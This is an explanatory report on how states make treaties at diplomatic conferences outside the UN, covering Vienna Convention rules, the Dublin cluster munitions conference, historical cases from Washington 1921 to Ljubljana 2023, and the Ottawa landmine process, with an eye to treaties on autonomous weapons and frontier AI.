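# Making treaties at diplomatic conferences outside the UN: precedents and prospects for AI

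## What is a diplomatic conference, and when is it outside the UN?

A diplomatic conference is a meeting of government delegates with authority to negotiate and adopt the text of a treaty. UN bodies call many of these conferences, but any government may call one, and the resulting treaty is just as binding on the states that join it. An outside conference is one that one or more governments call themselves, without a UN body convening it or a UN-serviced convention supplying its rules. Canada, Norway and Ireland were among the governments that used outside conferences to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

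Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, in a UN forum in Geneva. A single objection can stop a decision there. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported in November that Russia had blocked formal negotiations in the forum and that the 128 countries involved would keep talking until 2028. Governments that want binding rules on these weapons, or on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), therefore have reason to ask what legal force a treaty made elsewhere would have.

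### The legal basis

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Neither article requires a UN resolution or a UN venue. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith wherever they negotiated it.

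The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* had 118 parties as of February 2026, according to an encyclopedia article on it, so many states have never joined. This matters less for the rules on adopting a text, because the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a manual for drafters, says they codify customary international law. Customary law is practice that states follow as a legal duty, and it binds them even without a treaty.

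### From invitation to adopted text

Ireland called a conference in Dublin in May 2008 to ban cluster munitions. It illustrates the procedure well because its full record is public in the *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The host first decides whom to invite and in what capacity. Ireland invited as full participants only those states that had endorsed a declaration from an earlier meeting in Wellington. This was an entry declaration, a political statement of the treaty's aim that a state must endorse before it may negotiate as a full participant. Other states could attend as observers, without a vote. The conference had 107 participating states and 20 observers.

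Each delegation then hands in credentials, a document from the head of state, head of government or foreign minister that names its representatives. In Dublin, credentials were due within 24 hours of the opening, if possible. If one delegation objected to another's presence, the challenged delegation kept its seat and all its rights until the conference ruled on the objection. Credentials cover only the conference. As the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains, a delegate signing the treaty needs a separate document called full powers, unless that person is the head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

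At the first meeting, the delegates elect a president and adopt an agenda and rules of procedure. The rules set the majority needed to adopt the treaty and the draft that delegates negotiate from. In Dublin, Rule 30 made a text dated 21 January 2008 the "basic proposal". Delegations that wanted changes to it had to propose them, and they filed about 70 proposals.

A Committee of the Whole, made up of all participating states and chaired by the conference president, did the detailed work. It met 16 times in ten days. The president issued compromise wording article by article, and finally a complete draft. The committee could decide by simple majority, but the plenary, the formal meeting of the whole conference, needed a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. The plenary agreed on the text on 28 May and formally adopted it two days later.

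Adopting a treaty settles its wording, but delegates must still authenticate the text by confirming that it is the definitive version. They can do this by signing or initialling either the treaty or the final act, the conference's closing record, which usually includes the treaty text and sometimes has resolutions attached. Signing the final act does not commit a state to anything in the treaty.

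### One objection or two thirds

Under the consensus rule, a conference adopts a text only if no participating state objects. *An Agenda for Action* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) quotes a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A government with doubts can therefore let a text through by staying silent or block it by objecting.

Under the two-thirds rule, a conference adopts a text if two thirds of the states present and voting approve it. The Dublin rules counted only votes for and against, so states that abstained were left out of the total. At a conference of 107 states, adoption would take 72 votes if every state voted for or against, and 58 if 20 states abstained.

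| Rule | Votes that count | Needed to adopt | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | none taken | no objection | 1 objection |
| Two thirds, all states vote | 107 | 72 in favour | 36 against |
| Two thirds, 17 states abstain | 90 | 60 in favour | 31 against |

If 17 of the 107 states at a conference abstain, 56 per cent of the states in the room can adopt a treaty by vote, but under consensus a single objecting state can block it.

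Article 9(2) of the Vienna Convention makes two thirds the default at an international conference. States may choose a different rule, but only by the same two-thirds majority, so delegations that want a veto at an outside conference must first persuade two thirds of the room to grant it. (Where states draw up a treaty without a conference, Article 9(1) requires the consent of all of them.)

In practice, the choice between consensus and voting is less stark. The Dublin rules required delegates to seek general agreement first. The president could recommend a vote only if all feasible efforts had failed, and only after consulting the vice-presidents. According to Human Rights Watch, the 107 states adopted the convention by acclamation, so no vote was needed. The voting rule probably still mattered, because any delegation thinking of holding out knew that the others could go ahead without it.

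A state that loses such a vote is also not bound by the result. Adoption only fixes the words of a treaty, and any state can decline to join it, however it voted. The main weakness of the two-thirds rule is that the 35 states that lose the vote may include every state whose conduct the other 72 hoped to change. Consensus protects against that outcome, but it lets any one of the 107 prevent the rest from making a treaty even among themselves.

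### From signature to binding force

After adoption, the treaty opens for signature, often months later and in another city. Signing does not normally make a state a party, meaning a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

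Most states become parties by ratifying. Governments use the time after signature to win approval at home and pass any laws they need. According to the *Treaty Handbook*, even after its parliament approves, a state must deposit a formal instrument of ratification internationally, and it generally has no deadline for doing so. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying but takes only one step.

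A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind its parties. The negotiators choose the condition for this. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications or equivalent acts. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35, and more than ten years passed between its opening for signature in May 1969 and its entry into force in January 1980. The cluster munitions treaty took less than two years. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Convention on Cluster Munitions*, it was adopted on 30 May 2008, opened for signature on 3 December 2008 and entered into force on 1 August 2010.

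The clause on entry into force can give individual states a veto even when the conference's rules of procedure do not. If a treaty has no provision on entry into force, and the negotiating states have not agreed on one separately, Article 24 requires all of them to consent before it binds anyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can block its entry into force.

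Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still become binding on non-parties, but only as custom and only if states come to recognise it as such. So 60 or 72 governments can write a treaty over a great power's objections, but writing it does not bind that power. The same limit applies to treaties made at UN conferences.

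A treaty needs a depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty and records who has joined or left. For treaties made outside the UN and other international organisations, the *Treaty Handbook* describes it as customary for the state that hosted the conference to be the depositary. Several governments can share the task, as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States do for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States may prefer the UN Secretary-General, but the Secretary-General must agree, and the general policy is to accept only treaties from UN bodies and conferences called by the UN. The cluster munitions treaty is an exception, since states send their ratifications to the UN although Ireland called the conference.

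The other job is registration. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register all their treaties with the UN Secretariat. The rule dates back to the League of Nations and was meant to end secret diplomacy. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ. But registration comes after a treaty enters into force, so it does not make the treaty binding, and the Secretariat does not judge a treaty's merits when registering it.

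### Degrees of distance from the UN

Treaty-making can involve the UN to varying degrees, and the Dublin conference was largely independent of it. Ireland called the conference and supplied its president, its secretariat and the archive for its papers. But the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, addressed it by video, several UN agencies observed, and the conference asked the UN to prepare the Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts at Ireland's expense. The conference was outside the UN because no UN body had called it or controlled its rules.

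Some regional organisations, such as the Council of Europe, are separate from the UN and have their own procedures for making treaties. The Vienna Convention also applies to these treaties, subject to any relevant rules of the organisation (Article 5). Such treaties are made outside the UN but not, strictly speaking, at a conference outside the UN. Other regional treaties are made within the UN, which has its own regional commissions. States have made treaties under these commissions on matters such as vehicle inspections.

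Conventions that have their own members but rely on UN staff are closer to the UN. The most important of these for AI is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for the autonomous weapons talks. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes it as a framework convention with five protocols. The framework holds the general provisions, and each protocol bans or restricts a type of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025.

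Any party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons may propose a new protocol under Article 8. This process can work: the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it. But members decide by consensus, on procedure as well as substance. Human Rights Watch reports that in March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting on autonomous weapons. The dispute took up two days, and delegates met informally for the other three. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and wants the talks to move elsewhere, but the episode does show that one member's objection can hold up formal talks.

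The Conference on Disarmament, despite its name, is a standing negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, not a diplomatic conference that meets to conclude one treaty. It adopts its own rules and agenda, but UNODA staff service its meetings, the UN budget includes its costs, and it reports to the General Assembly. It also decides by consensus. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, members treat this rule as giving each of them a veto, and an objector need not give reasons. The conference and its predecessors negotiated major arms control treaties, but *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* dates its last agreement to the 1996 test ban. In February 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of its "total deadlock", according to NTI's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*.

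The General Assembly conference, which the UN General Assembly calls by resolution, is the type of diplomatic conference closest to the UN. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties came from one. According to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, the Assembly decided in December 1966 to convene a conference on the law of treaties and asked the Secretary-General to open its two sessions in early 1968 and early 1969. A conference of this type is fully a UN process, but it doesn't have to work by consensus. The one that produced the 2017 nuclear weapons ban could vote, so states can drop the consensus rule without leaving the UN.

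### Treaties and declarations

Governments also issue joint declarations, at summits and elsewhere, and these can look much like treaties. A treaty differs in that the states intend it to create obligations under international law, whatever the document is called. According to the *Treaty Handbook*, an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding may count as a treaty, but the Secretariat cannot register a political statement without legal content. Registering a document does not turn it into a treaty.

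The cluster munitions process produced both kinds of text. In the Oslo Declaration of February 2007, a group of states committed to concluding a "legally binding international instrument" by the end of 2008. This was a political promise, so a government that broke it would have suffered embarrassment but no legal consequence. The convention that followed legally bound its parties to give up the weapons.

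## What treaties have governments made at conferences they called themselves?

Governments called their own treaty conferences long before the UN existed, and they still do. The six cases in this section run from 1921 to 2023 and deal with warships, civil aviation, the protection of war victims, Antarctica, nuclear tests and cooperation between prosecutors. The war victims case covers two conferences in Geneva, both called by Switzerland.

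Most of these treaties follow one of two patterns. In the first, the few states that have a capability agree among themselves, and others join later if the treaty lets them. In the second, a host that most governments trust invites all states from the start.

| Conference | Called by | States | Length | How it decided | The treaty since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1921–22 | United States | 9 (5 on navies) | 12 weeks | agreement of all five naval powers | ended in 1936 |
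| Chicago 1944 | United States | 52 | 37 days | votes, with the main dispute moved to optional agreements | 193 parties |
| Geneva 1949 | Switzerland | 59 | 16 weeks | votes | 196 parties |
| Geneva 1974–77 | Switzerland | over 100 | four sessions | two-thirds rule, consensus where possible | over 170 parties to the main protocol |
| Washington 1959 | United States | 12 | 7 weeks | unanimity | 58 parties |
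| Moscow 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | 3 | 11 days | agreement of all three | over 120 parties |
| Ljubljana 2023 | core group of six | about 70 | 12 days | consensus | open for signature since 2024 |

### Five navies in Washington, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the warship programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, gives this arms race as the immediate reason for the conference. The race was also straining all three countries' budgets. The United States informally proposed the conference on 8 July 1921 and invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan on 11 August, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal also came, for parallel talks on East Asia. Britain had suggested a preliminary conference, but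 the Americans refused.

That refusal allowed US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes to surprise the other delegations on the opening day, 12 November. He proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (in practice, battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then stay at a ratio of 10:10:6. Because Hughes offered to scrap American ships too, the other delegations could not dismiss the plan as a demand on them alone, and it became the starting point for all later bargaining.

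A committee of the five naval powers did the detailed work and reported to the full conference. The treaty was to take effect only when all five had ratified it, so each had a veto and voting would have been of little use.

Japan found the terms hardest to accept. Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes was offering 60. On the final figures, the gap was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, overrode his officers' protests. According to 1914-1918-online, he argued that Japan needed the treaty for its finances and for good relations with the United States. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred new fortifications and naval bases on many of the Pacific islands held by the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain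 gave up its lead in battleships but avoided an arms race in which it might have come third. France and Italy took part largely because Britain did not want to be the only European power with limits on its navy.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also listed 28 American ships for scrapping, 13 of them unfinished. Each party had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship was, but there were no inspectors to check.

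No other state could join, because the treaty had no accession clause. But the five parties agreed not to build warships for other countries above the treaty's size limits, and not to sell or give their own warships to other countries.

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923. Its main gap was that it limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and the powers soon began competing to build more. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to solve this. A conference in London in 1930 set limits on cruisers for Britain, Japan and the United States, but by then many Japanese officers had turned against the whole system of naval limits.

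Under Article XXIII, any party could end the treaty for all five on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed US regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

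Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty legally and on time. The treaty had lasted thirteen years, a respectable time for an arms treaty between navies that each saw the other as the most likely enemy. But Japan's membership depended on leaders who preferred an inferior ratio to a race they could not afford, and the treaty let their successors leave easily. Later agreements have not solved the problem of how limits should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed this treaty alongside several nuclear, biological and environmental ones and found that none named specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

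### Twelve states and a continent, 1959

The Antarctic conference also began with the states that had the capability, but other states could join its treaty. Twelve countries had run research programmes in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific project. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but both reserved the right to make them later.

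In May 1958, President Eisenhower invited eleven other governments to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica. Diplomats from the twelve countries held about 60 private meetings in Washington over 16 months, and the conference opened on 15 October 1959 only after they had narrowed most of their differences. The conference made decisions unanimously and finished in seven weeks. All twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961, once all of them had ratified it.

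The central bargain of the Antarctic Treaty is in Article IV, which leaves ownership of Antarctica unsettled. No state gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim or create a new one. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Unlike the naval treaty, it provides for inspection, and each state with a vote may send observers to any station at any time without asking permission.

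Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty. The original twelve parties have permanent votes, but a state that joins later can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a scientific station. Of the 58 parties, 29 can vote. New parties must therefore accept the existing rules before they get a say in them, which some governments have resented. In the 1980s, Malaysia led a campaign in the UN General Assembly to replace the treaty system with one run by all states. The treaty's parties mostly refused to take part in the Assembly's votes, and the campaign faded.

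No party has left the Antarctic Treaty. Argentina and Britain stayed in even after they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and in 1991 the voting members agreed on a protocol that bans mining. But the twelve original signatories gave up little in 1959, because none of them had a military base in Antarctica worth keeping or a profitable mine there. The treaty has kept rivals out of a competition that had barely begun, which is easier than getting them to scrap warships.

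### A test ban among three powers, 1963

A ban on nuclear tests did require the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to give something up. They had been negotiating one since 1958, first at a three-power conference in Geneva and then, from 1962, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee there. The talks stalled over inspections. Underground explosions could look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans and British wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet government would accept two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven.

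In June 1963 the three leaders agreed to send envoys to Moscow. Talks opened on 15 July, and the envoys initialled a treaty on 25 July. They finished this quickly by leaving out the difficult issue of banning underground tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from outside its territory. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border.

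The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, and it opened to all other states three days later. It entered into force on 10 October 1963, once all three original parties had ratified it. More than 120 states are now parties, though almost none of them had any say in the wording. They can't easily change it either, because an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the original three. In 1991, a large group of parties tried to use this procedure to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain blocked them.

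The treaty has worked well within its limits. The three powers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but they kept testing underground until the early 1990s and developed many new warheads that way. The ban therefore did more for public health than for disarmament.

France and China never joined the treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China exploded its first bomb a year after the treaty took effect and held its last atmospheric test in 1980. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to either country's decision to stop, but both were still testing in the atmosphere more than a decade after it took effect, even though more than a hundred non-nuclear states joined.

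### Everyone but the Soviet Union in Chicago, 1944

The Chicago conference mixed the two patterns. The United States, the leading power in civil aviation, invited nearly every country that was not an enemy. American airlines had kept flying through the war while most European ones were grounded, so the United States had a large stake in the result.

The invitation of 11 September 1944, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has published, went to the wartime allies, states associated with them, and the neutral countries of Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union, one of the most important countries invited, announced that it would stay away because Switzerland, Portugal and Spain would be there, according to a Tass statement reported in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944). Time reported that the six Soviet delegates had already reached Winnipeg and flew home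 from there. Historians have doubted that the guest list was the whole reason.

The conference opened on 1 November with 52 states and four rival drafts, one each from the United States, Britain and Canada and a joint one from Australia and New Zealand. It was planned for 25 days but lasted 37, according to ICAO's history of the conference. The Americans wanted airlines to compete freely, while the British wanted an international authority to regulate the market. By 20 November the talks had reached an impasse. Roosevelt and Churchill began exchanging telegrams about it the next day, but they did not resolve it.

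Each delegation had a vote, and votes settled some questions. In the election for an interim council, Latin American countries won seven seats and India won none, so Cuba gave up its seat to make room for India. But a majority vote could not have settled the commercial dispute, because an air treaty that either Britain or the United States refused to join would have been nearly worthless in 1944.

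The delegates instead took the dispute over commercial rights out of the main treaty, the Chicago Convention, which covers sovereignty over airspace, technical rules and a permanent organisation. They put those rights in two separate, optional agreements. One let airlines fly over a country or land there to refuel, and many states accepted it. The other let airlines carry paying passengers between countries, but few states joined it, and the United States itself soon withdrew. Since then, governments have mostly traded routes in bilateral deals, for which the conference had drafted a standard form.

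The Chicago convention became widely adopted, although Roosevelt and Churchill both considered it a failure, according to ICAO, because it did not divide up routes and markets. The conference had also written an interim agreement so that work could begin before the slow ratification process ended, and a provisional organisation was running by June 1945. The convention entered into force on 4 April 1947, after 26 ratifications. ICAO's official list, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, shows 193 parties. The 12 draft technical annexes from Chicago have grown to 19, which contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices by ICAO's count.

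The Soviet Union joined the aviation treaty on 15 October 1970, almost 26 years after its delegates turned back from the conference, which had left a council seat vacant for it. The treaty could work without the Soviet Union, whereas naval limits had needed Japan from the start, because two countries that agree on radio signals and runway markings benefit whether or not a third does the same. A Soviet airline that wanted to fly abroad also had to deal with rules other countries had already written.

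### Switzerland and the laws of war

The Soviet Union had objected to Switzerland's presence at the Chicago conference, but five years later it sent a delegation to a conference that Switzerland hosted in Geneva. The two countries had restored diplomatic relations in 1946. Switzerland also had a unique standing in this field, because it had hosted the conference that produced the first Geneva Convention in 1864 and was the depositary of the treaties that followed.

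The Swiss government used drafts prepared by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss organisation, rather than bringing its own plan as Hughes had. The Committee consulted government experts in 1947 and took the texts to a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in 1948. The Soviet Union attended neither meeting but came to the diplomatic conference, which ran from 21 April to 12 August 1949. Fifty-nine states took part with full powers, and four more sent observers.

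Delegates decided by vote, sometimes over substantial opposition. The most contested provision was Article 3, common to all four conventions, which sets minimum standards of humane treatment in civil wars. Many governments disliked having an international rule on how they treat rebels, but the article passed by 34 votes to 12, with one abstention. States that had opposed it then had to accept the article or stay out of the conventions, and all of them eventually joined.

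The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers on land, wounded and shipwrecked forces at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. They needed only two ratifications to enter into force, and did so on 21 October 1950. They now have 196 parties, including every UN member, and no party has withdrawn. A party may withdraw on one year's notice, but if it is at war, its withdrawal has no effect until peace is concluded. However, states and armed groups have often broken the rules.

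By the 1970s the conventions needed updating for guerrilla wars and aerial bombing, and Switzerland called a second conference. It took four sessions, one a year from 1974 to 1977, with more than 100 states at each. States spent much of the first session arguing over who could attend. Newly independent states wanted seats for national liberation movements, and wanted wars against colonial rule to count as international conflicts. The conference admitted the movements but gave them no vote. Article 1(4) of the new Protocol I, which treats such wars as international, eventually passed by 87 votes to 1, with Israel voting against and 11 states abstaining.

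The conference adopted two protocols on 8 June 1977, and they entered into force in December 1978. Protocol I, on international conflicts, has more than 170 parties, and Protocol II, on civil wars, has slightly fewer. The United States signed both but has ratified neither, and India and Israel have joined neither. Both protocols have wide membership, but less than the 1949 conventions. The two-thirds rule allowed the majority to write Article 1(4) into Protocol I, and the article later became one of the American government's main reasons for rejecting that protocol.

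A trusted host could get states to attend a conference but could not make them deal with the weapons they cared about most. In 1949, the delegates voted that a Soviet proposal on atomic weapons was outside their mandate. In the 1970s, the Red Cross kept nuclear weapons out of its drafts, and a committee on conventional weapons such as incendiaries and mines could not agree on any bans. The conference recommended a separate meeting on those conventional weapons. The UN held that meeting in 1979 and 1980, and it produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have held talks on autonomous weapons.

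### A small core group in Ljubljana, 2023

The most recent case concerns how states help one another prosecute genocide and war crimes. A prosecutor often needs a suspect, a witness or a bank record from another country. Older treaties oblige states to punish many of these crimes but give few details on how to cooperate.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Slovenia began pressing for a new treaty in 2011, and Argentina, Senegal and Mongolia joined them. These six formed the core group, meaning the few governments that start a treaty process, host its meetings and draft its texts. None was a great power or had Switzerland's long history as a host. They built support over several years, with preparatory conferences in the Netherlands in 2017 and 2019, and the pandemic then delayed them further. The landmine and cluster munition treaties had also started with small groups of governments.

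About 70 states took part in the diplomatic conference, which Slovenia hosted in Ljubljana from 15 to 26 May 2023. On the last day they adopted by consensus a convention on extradition and legal assistance. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Annexes extend the treaty to further crimes, including torture and aggression, for states that accept them.

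More than 30 states signed the treaty in The Hague in February 2024, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Their absence matters less than it would for a test ban, since Belgium and Argentina can send each other evidence without them. The negotiators seem to have had this in mind when they required only three ratifications for entry into force. The treaty is too new to have much of a record in court. Its reach will depend on whether the countries where suspects take refuge decide to join, and the core group has no way to make them.

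### By necessity or by choice

Only the Washington conference of 1921 and the Chicago conference of 1944 had to be held outside the UN, because it did not yet exist. The League of Nations existed in 1921, but the US Senate had voted not to join it, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts. The United States could hardly have led a naval conference there. In 1944, governments were still designing the UN. The existing aviation treaties were no substitute, since the Paris Convention of 1919 had only 33 parties and the Havana Convention of 1928 had only 11.

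The Chicago delegates expected a general peace organisation to be set up. Article 64 of their convention therefore let the new aviation body, ICAO, make arrangements with such an organisation, and ICAO became a UN specialised agency on 3 October 1947. A treaty made outside the UN can thus be brought into the UN system later if its drafters leave that option open.

The other conferences were held outside the UN by choice, for different reasons. Switzerland hosted the 1949 conference partly out of tradition and partly because the UN did not want the job. The International Law Commission declined that year to study the laws of war, because most of its members feared the public would take it as a lack of confidence in the UN's ability to keep the peace. By the 1970s the UN was no longer reluctant. The General Assembly had been calling for new rules since 1968, and governments could have chosen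 a UN conference. They stayed with the Swiss host and the Red Cross drafts, and the UN sent observers.

The twelve Antarctic powers chose to keep the UN out. India had tried in 1956 and again in 1958 to put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda, and Argentina and Chile in particular objected to outsiders discussing land they considered their own. A small conference protected the twelve governments' influence as well as peace on the continent. In 1963, three nuclear powers negotiated in Moscow, although they already had the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, whose membership the General Assembly had endorsed, because three governments could agree faster than eighteen.

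The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention is harder to classify. Its supporters took the idea to a suitable UN body, the crime commission in Vienna, in 2013, but met too much resistance to start negotiations. They were legally free to keep trying there, so they chose to go outside the UN, but by then they had little reason to expect the commission to produce a treaty.

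## How did states ban landmines and cluster munitions after UN talks stalled?

States first tried to deal with landmines and cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions require consensus, and those that wanted a ban failed to get one for either weapon. Each time, a single government then offered to host talks elsewhere, and a treaty followed within two years. The Ottawa Process produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The Oslo Process copied the Ottawa Process and produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

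The fullest accounts come from people who wanted the bans to succeed. Maslen and Herby wrote *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) as members of the Red Cross delegation to the landmine negotiation. Borrie followed the cluster munitions talks as a UN researcher, and Norway paid for his book, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). Human Rights Watch campaigned for both treaties. The opponents' own statements at the time are often a better guide to their reasons.

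### A weak protocol on mines

Antipersonnel mines explode when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on them or comes close. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines restricted how armies could use them. As civilian casualties mounted in countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, France called in 1993 for a conference to review the convention. The conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol.

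The amended protocol fell well short of a ban. It required antipersonnel mines to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded minefields to destroy themselves after a set time, but a state could delay meeting both requirements for up to nine years. The protocol also covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person sets them off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected to "primarily" because a government could claim that a mine had another main purpose. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, according to Maslen and Herby, but the consensus rule prevented them from getting one. As the conference closed, Canada announced that it would invite pro-ban states to a meeting later that year.

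### Axworthy's challenge

That meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Governments that endorsed a draft declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully, and others could observe. Maslen and Herby list 50 full participants, including the United States, and 24 observers, including Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch therefore overstates the support when it writes of 75 "pro-ban" states in Ottawa.

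Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. This surprised the delegates, who had come to discuss strategy. The president of the ICRC immediately supported the idea, as did the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Axworthy himself had doubts at the time. "I confess to being unsure of the results," he told delegates in December 1997, in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

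Canada and the United States jointly proposed a UN General Assembly resolution urging states to "pursue vigorously" a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. The Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1996 with 155 to 157 votes in favour (sources differ), none against and ten abstentions. The resolution did not say where states should negotiate, so it suited both Canada and the governments that preferred the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block a treaty. In January 1997 the Clinton administration said it would seek a ban through the Conference on Disarmament.

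Canada had reason to hope that the Conference on Disarmament would stay deadlocked for a while, because talks on mines there would have given wavering governments a respectable reason to stay out of Canada's process. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reported from the final negotiation that Canada publicly supported taking up mines in the Conference but had not named a firm date. Sources close to the Canadian government said it wanted no agreement to do so until the Ottawa treaty was ready. The Conference's members failed to agree that spring and summer.

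### One draft, rewritten by one government

Austria supplied the draft treaty. According to Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the Austrian delegation brought a text to Ottawa and sent a slightly altered version around the world in November 1996. The core group that formed to support the process initially consisted of Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland.

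Austria listened to comments on the draft landmine treaty and rewrote the text itself. In many UN negotiations, the working text instead includes every delegation's preferred wording in square brackets, and delegates try to remove the brackets one pair at a time. Austria showed revisions to the core group first, then sent a second draft to all governments on 14 March 1997 and a third on 14 May. A delegation that disliked a passage had to persuade the Austrians to change it or wait for the final conference.

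Meetings drew 111 states to Vienna in February, 121 to Bonn in April and 156 to Brussels in June. The draft treaty changed a good deal. Austria first proposed that states destroy their stockpiles within one year. Several governments called this unrealistic, so the second draft allowed three years, and the final treaty allowed four.

Clearing mines already in the ground was harder, because some countries would need decades. The first draft gave states five years, and the second gave them ten years for defined minefields but set no deadline for mines elsewhere. The ICRC thought a duty to clear mines "as soon as possible" would lose its urgency, but worried that a strict deadline would keep the worst-affected countries out of the treaty. It proposed keeping the ten years and letting states apply for extensions. The negotiators eventually applied this rule to all mined areas. The ICRC and the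 campaigners also persuaded them to remove the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

The states that wanted a ban disagreed most about checking compliance. Germany wanted inspections similar to those in arms control treaties and hosted the Bonn meeting to discuss them. Mexico opposed verification, partly because it saw the treaty as humanitarian law and partly because it thought inspections impractical. Antipersonnel mines are small, cheap and easy to hide. The eventual compromise lets a majority of the parties send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of cheating, on at least 72 hours' notice. The drafters also softened the vocabulary by calling the state that receives the mission "requested" rather than "inspected".

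The Brussels meeting determined which states would negotiate the treaty. At Belgium's request, the rival forum, the Conference on Disarmament, circulated the meeting's declaration as an official document in *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat of the Conference* (1997). The signatories called for a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiles and help with clearance. They agreed to send the Austrian draft to a diplomatic conference in Oslo and to aim to sign a treaty in Ottawa before the end of the year. The declaration received 97 signatures, and the organisers had decided that 45 would be enough for credibility.

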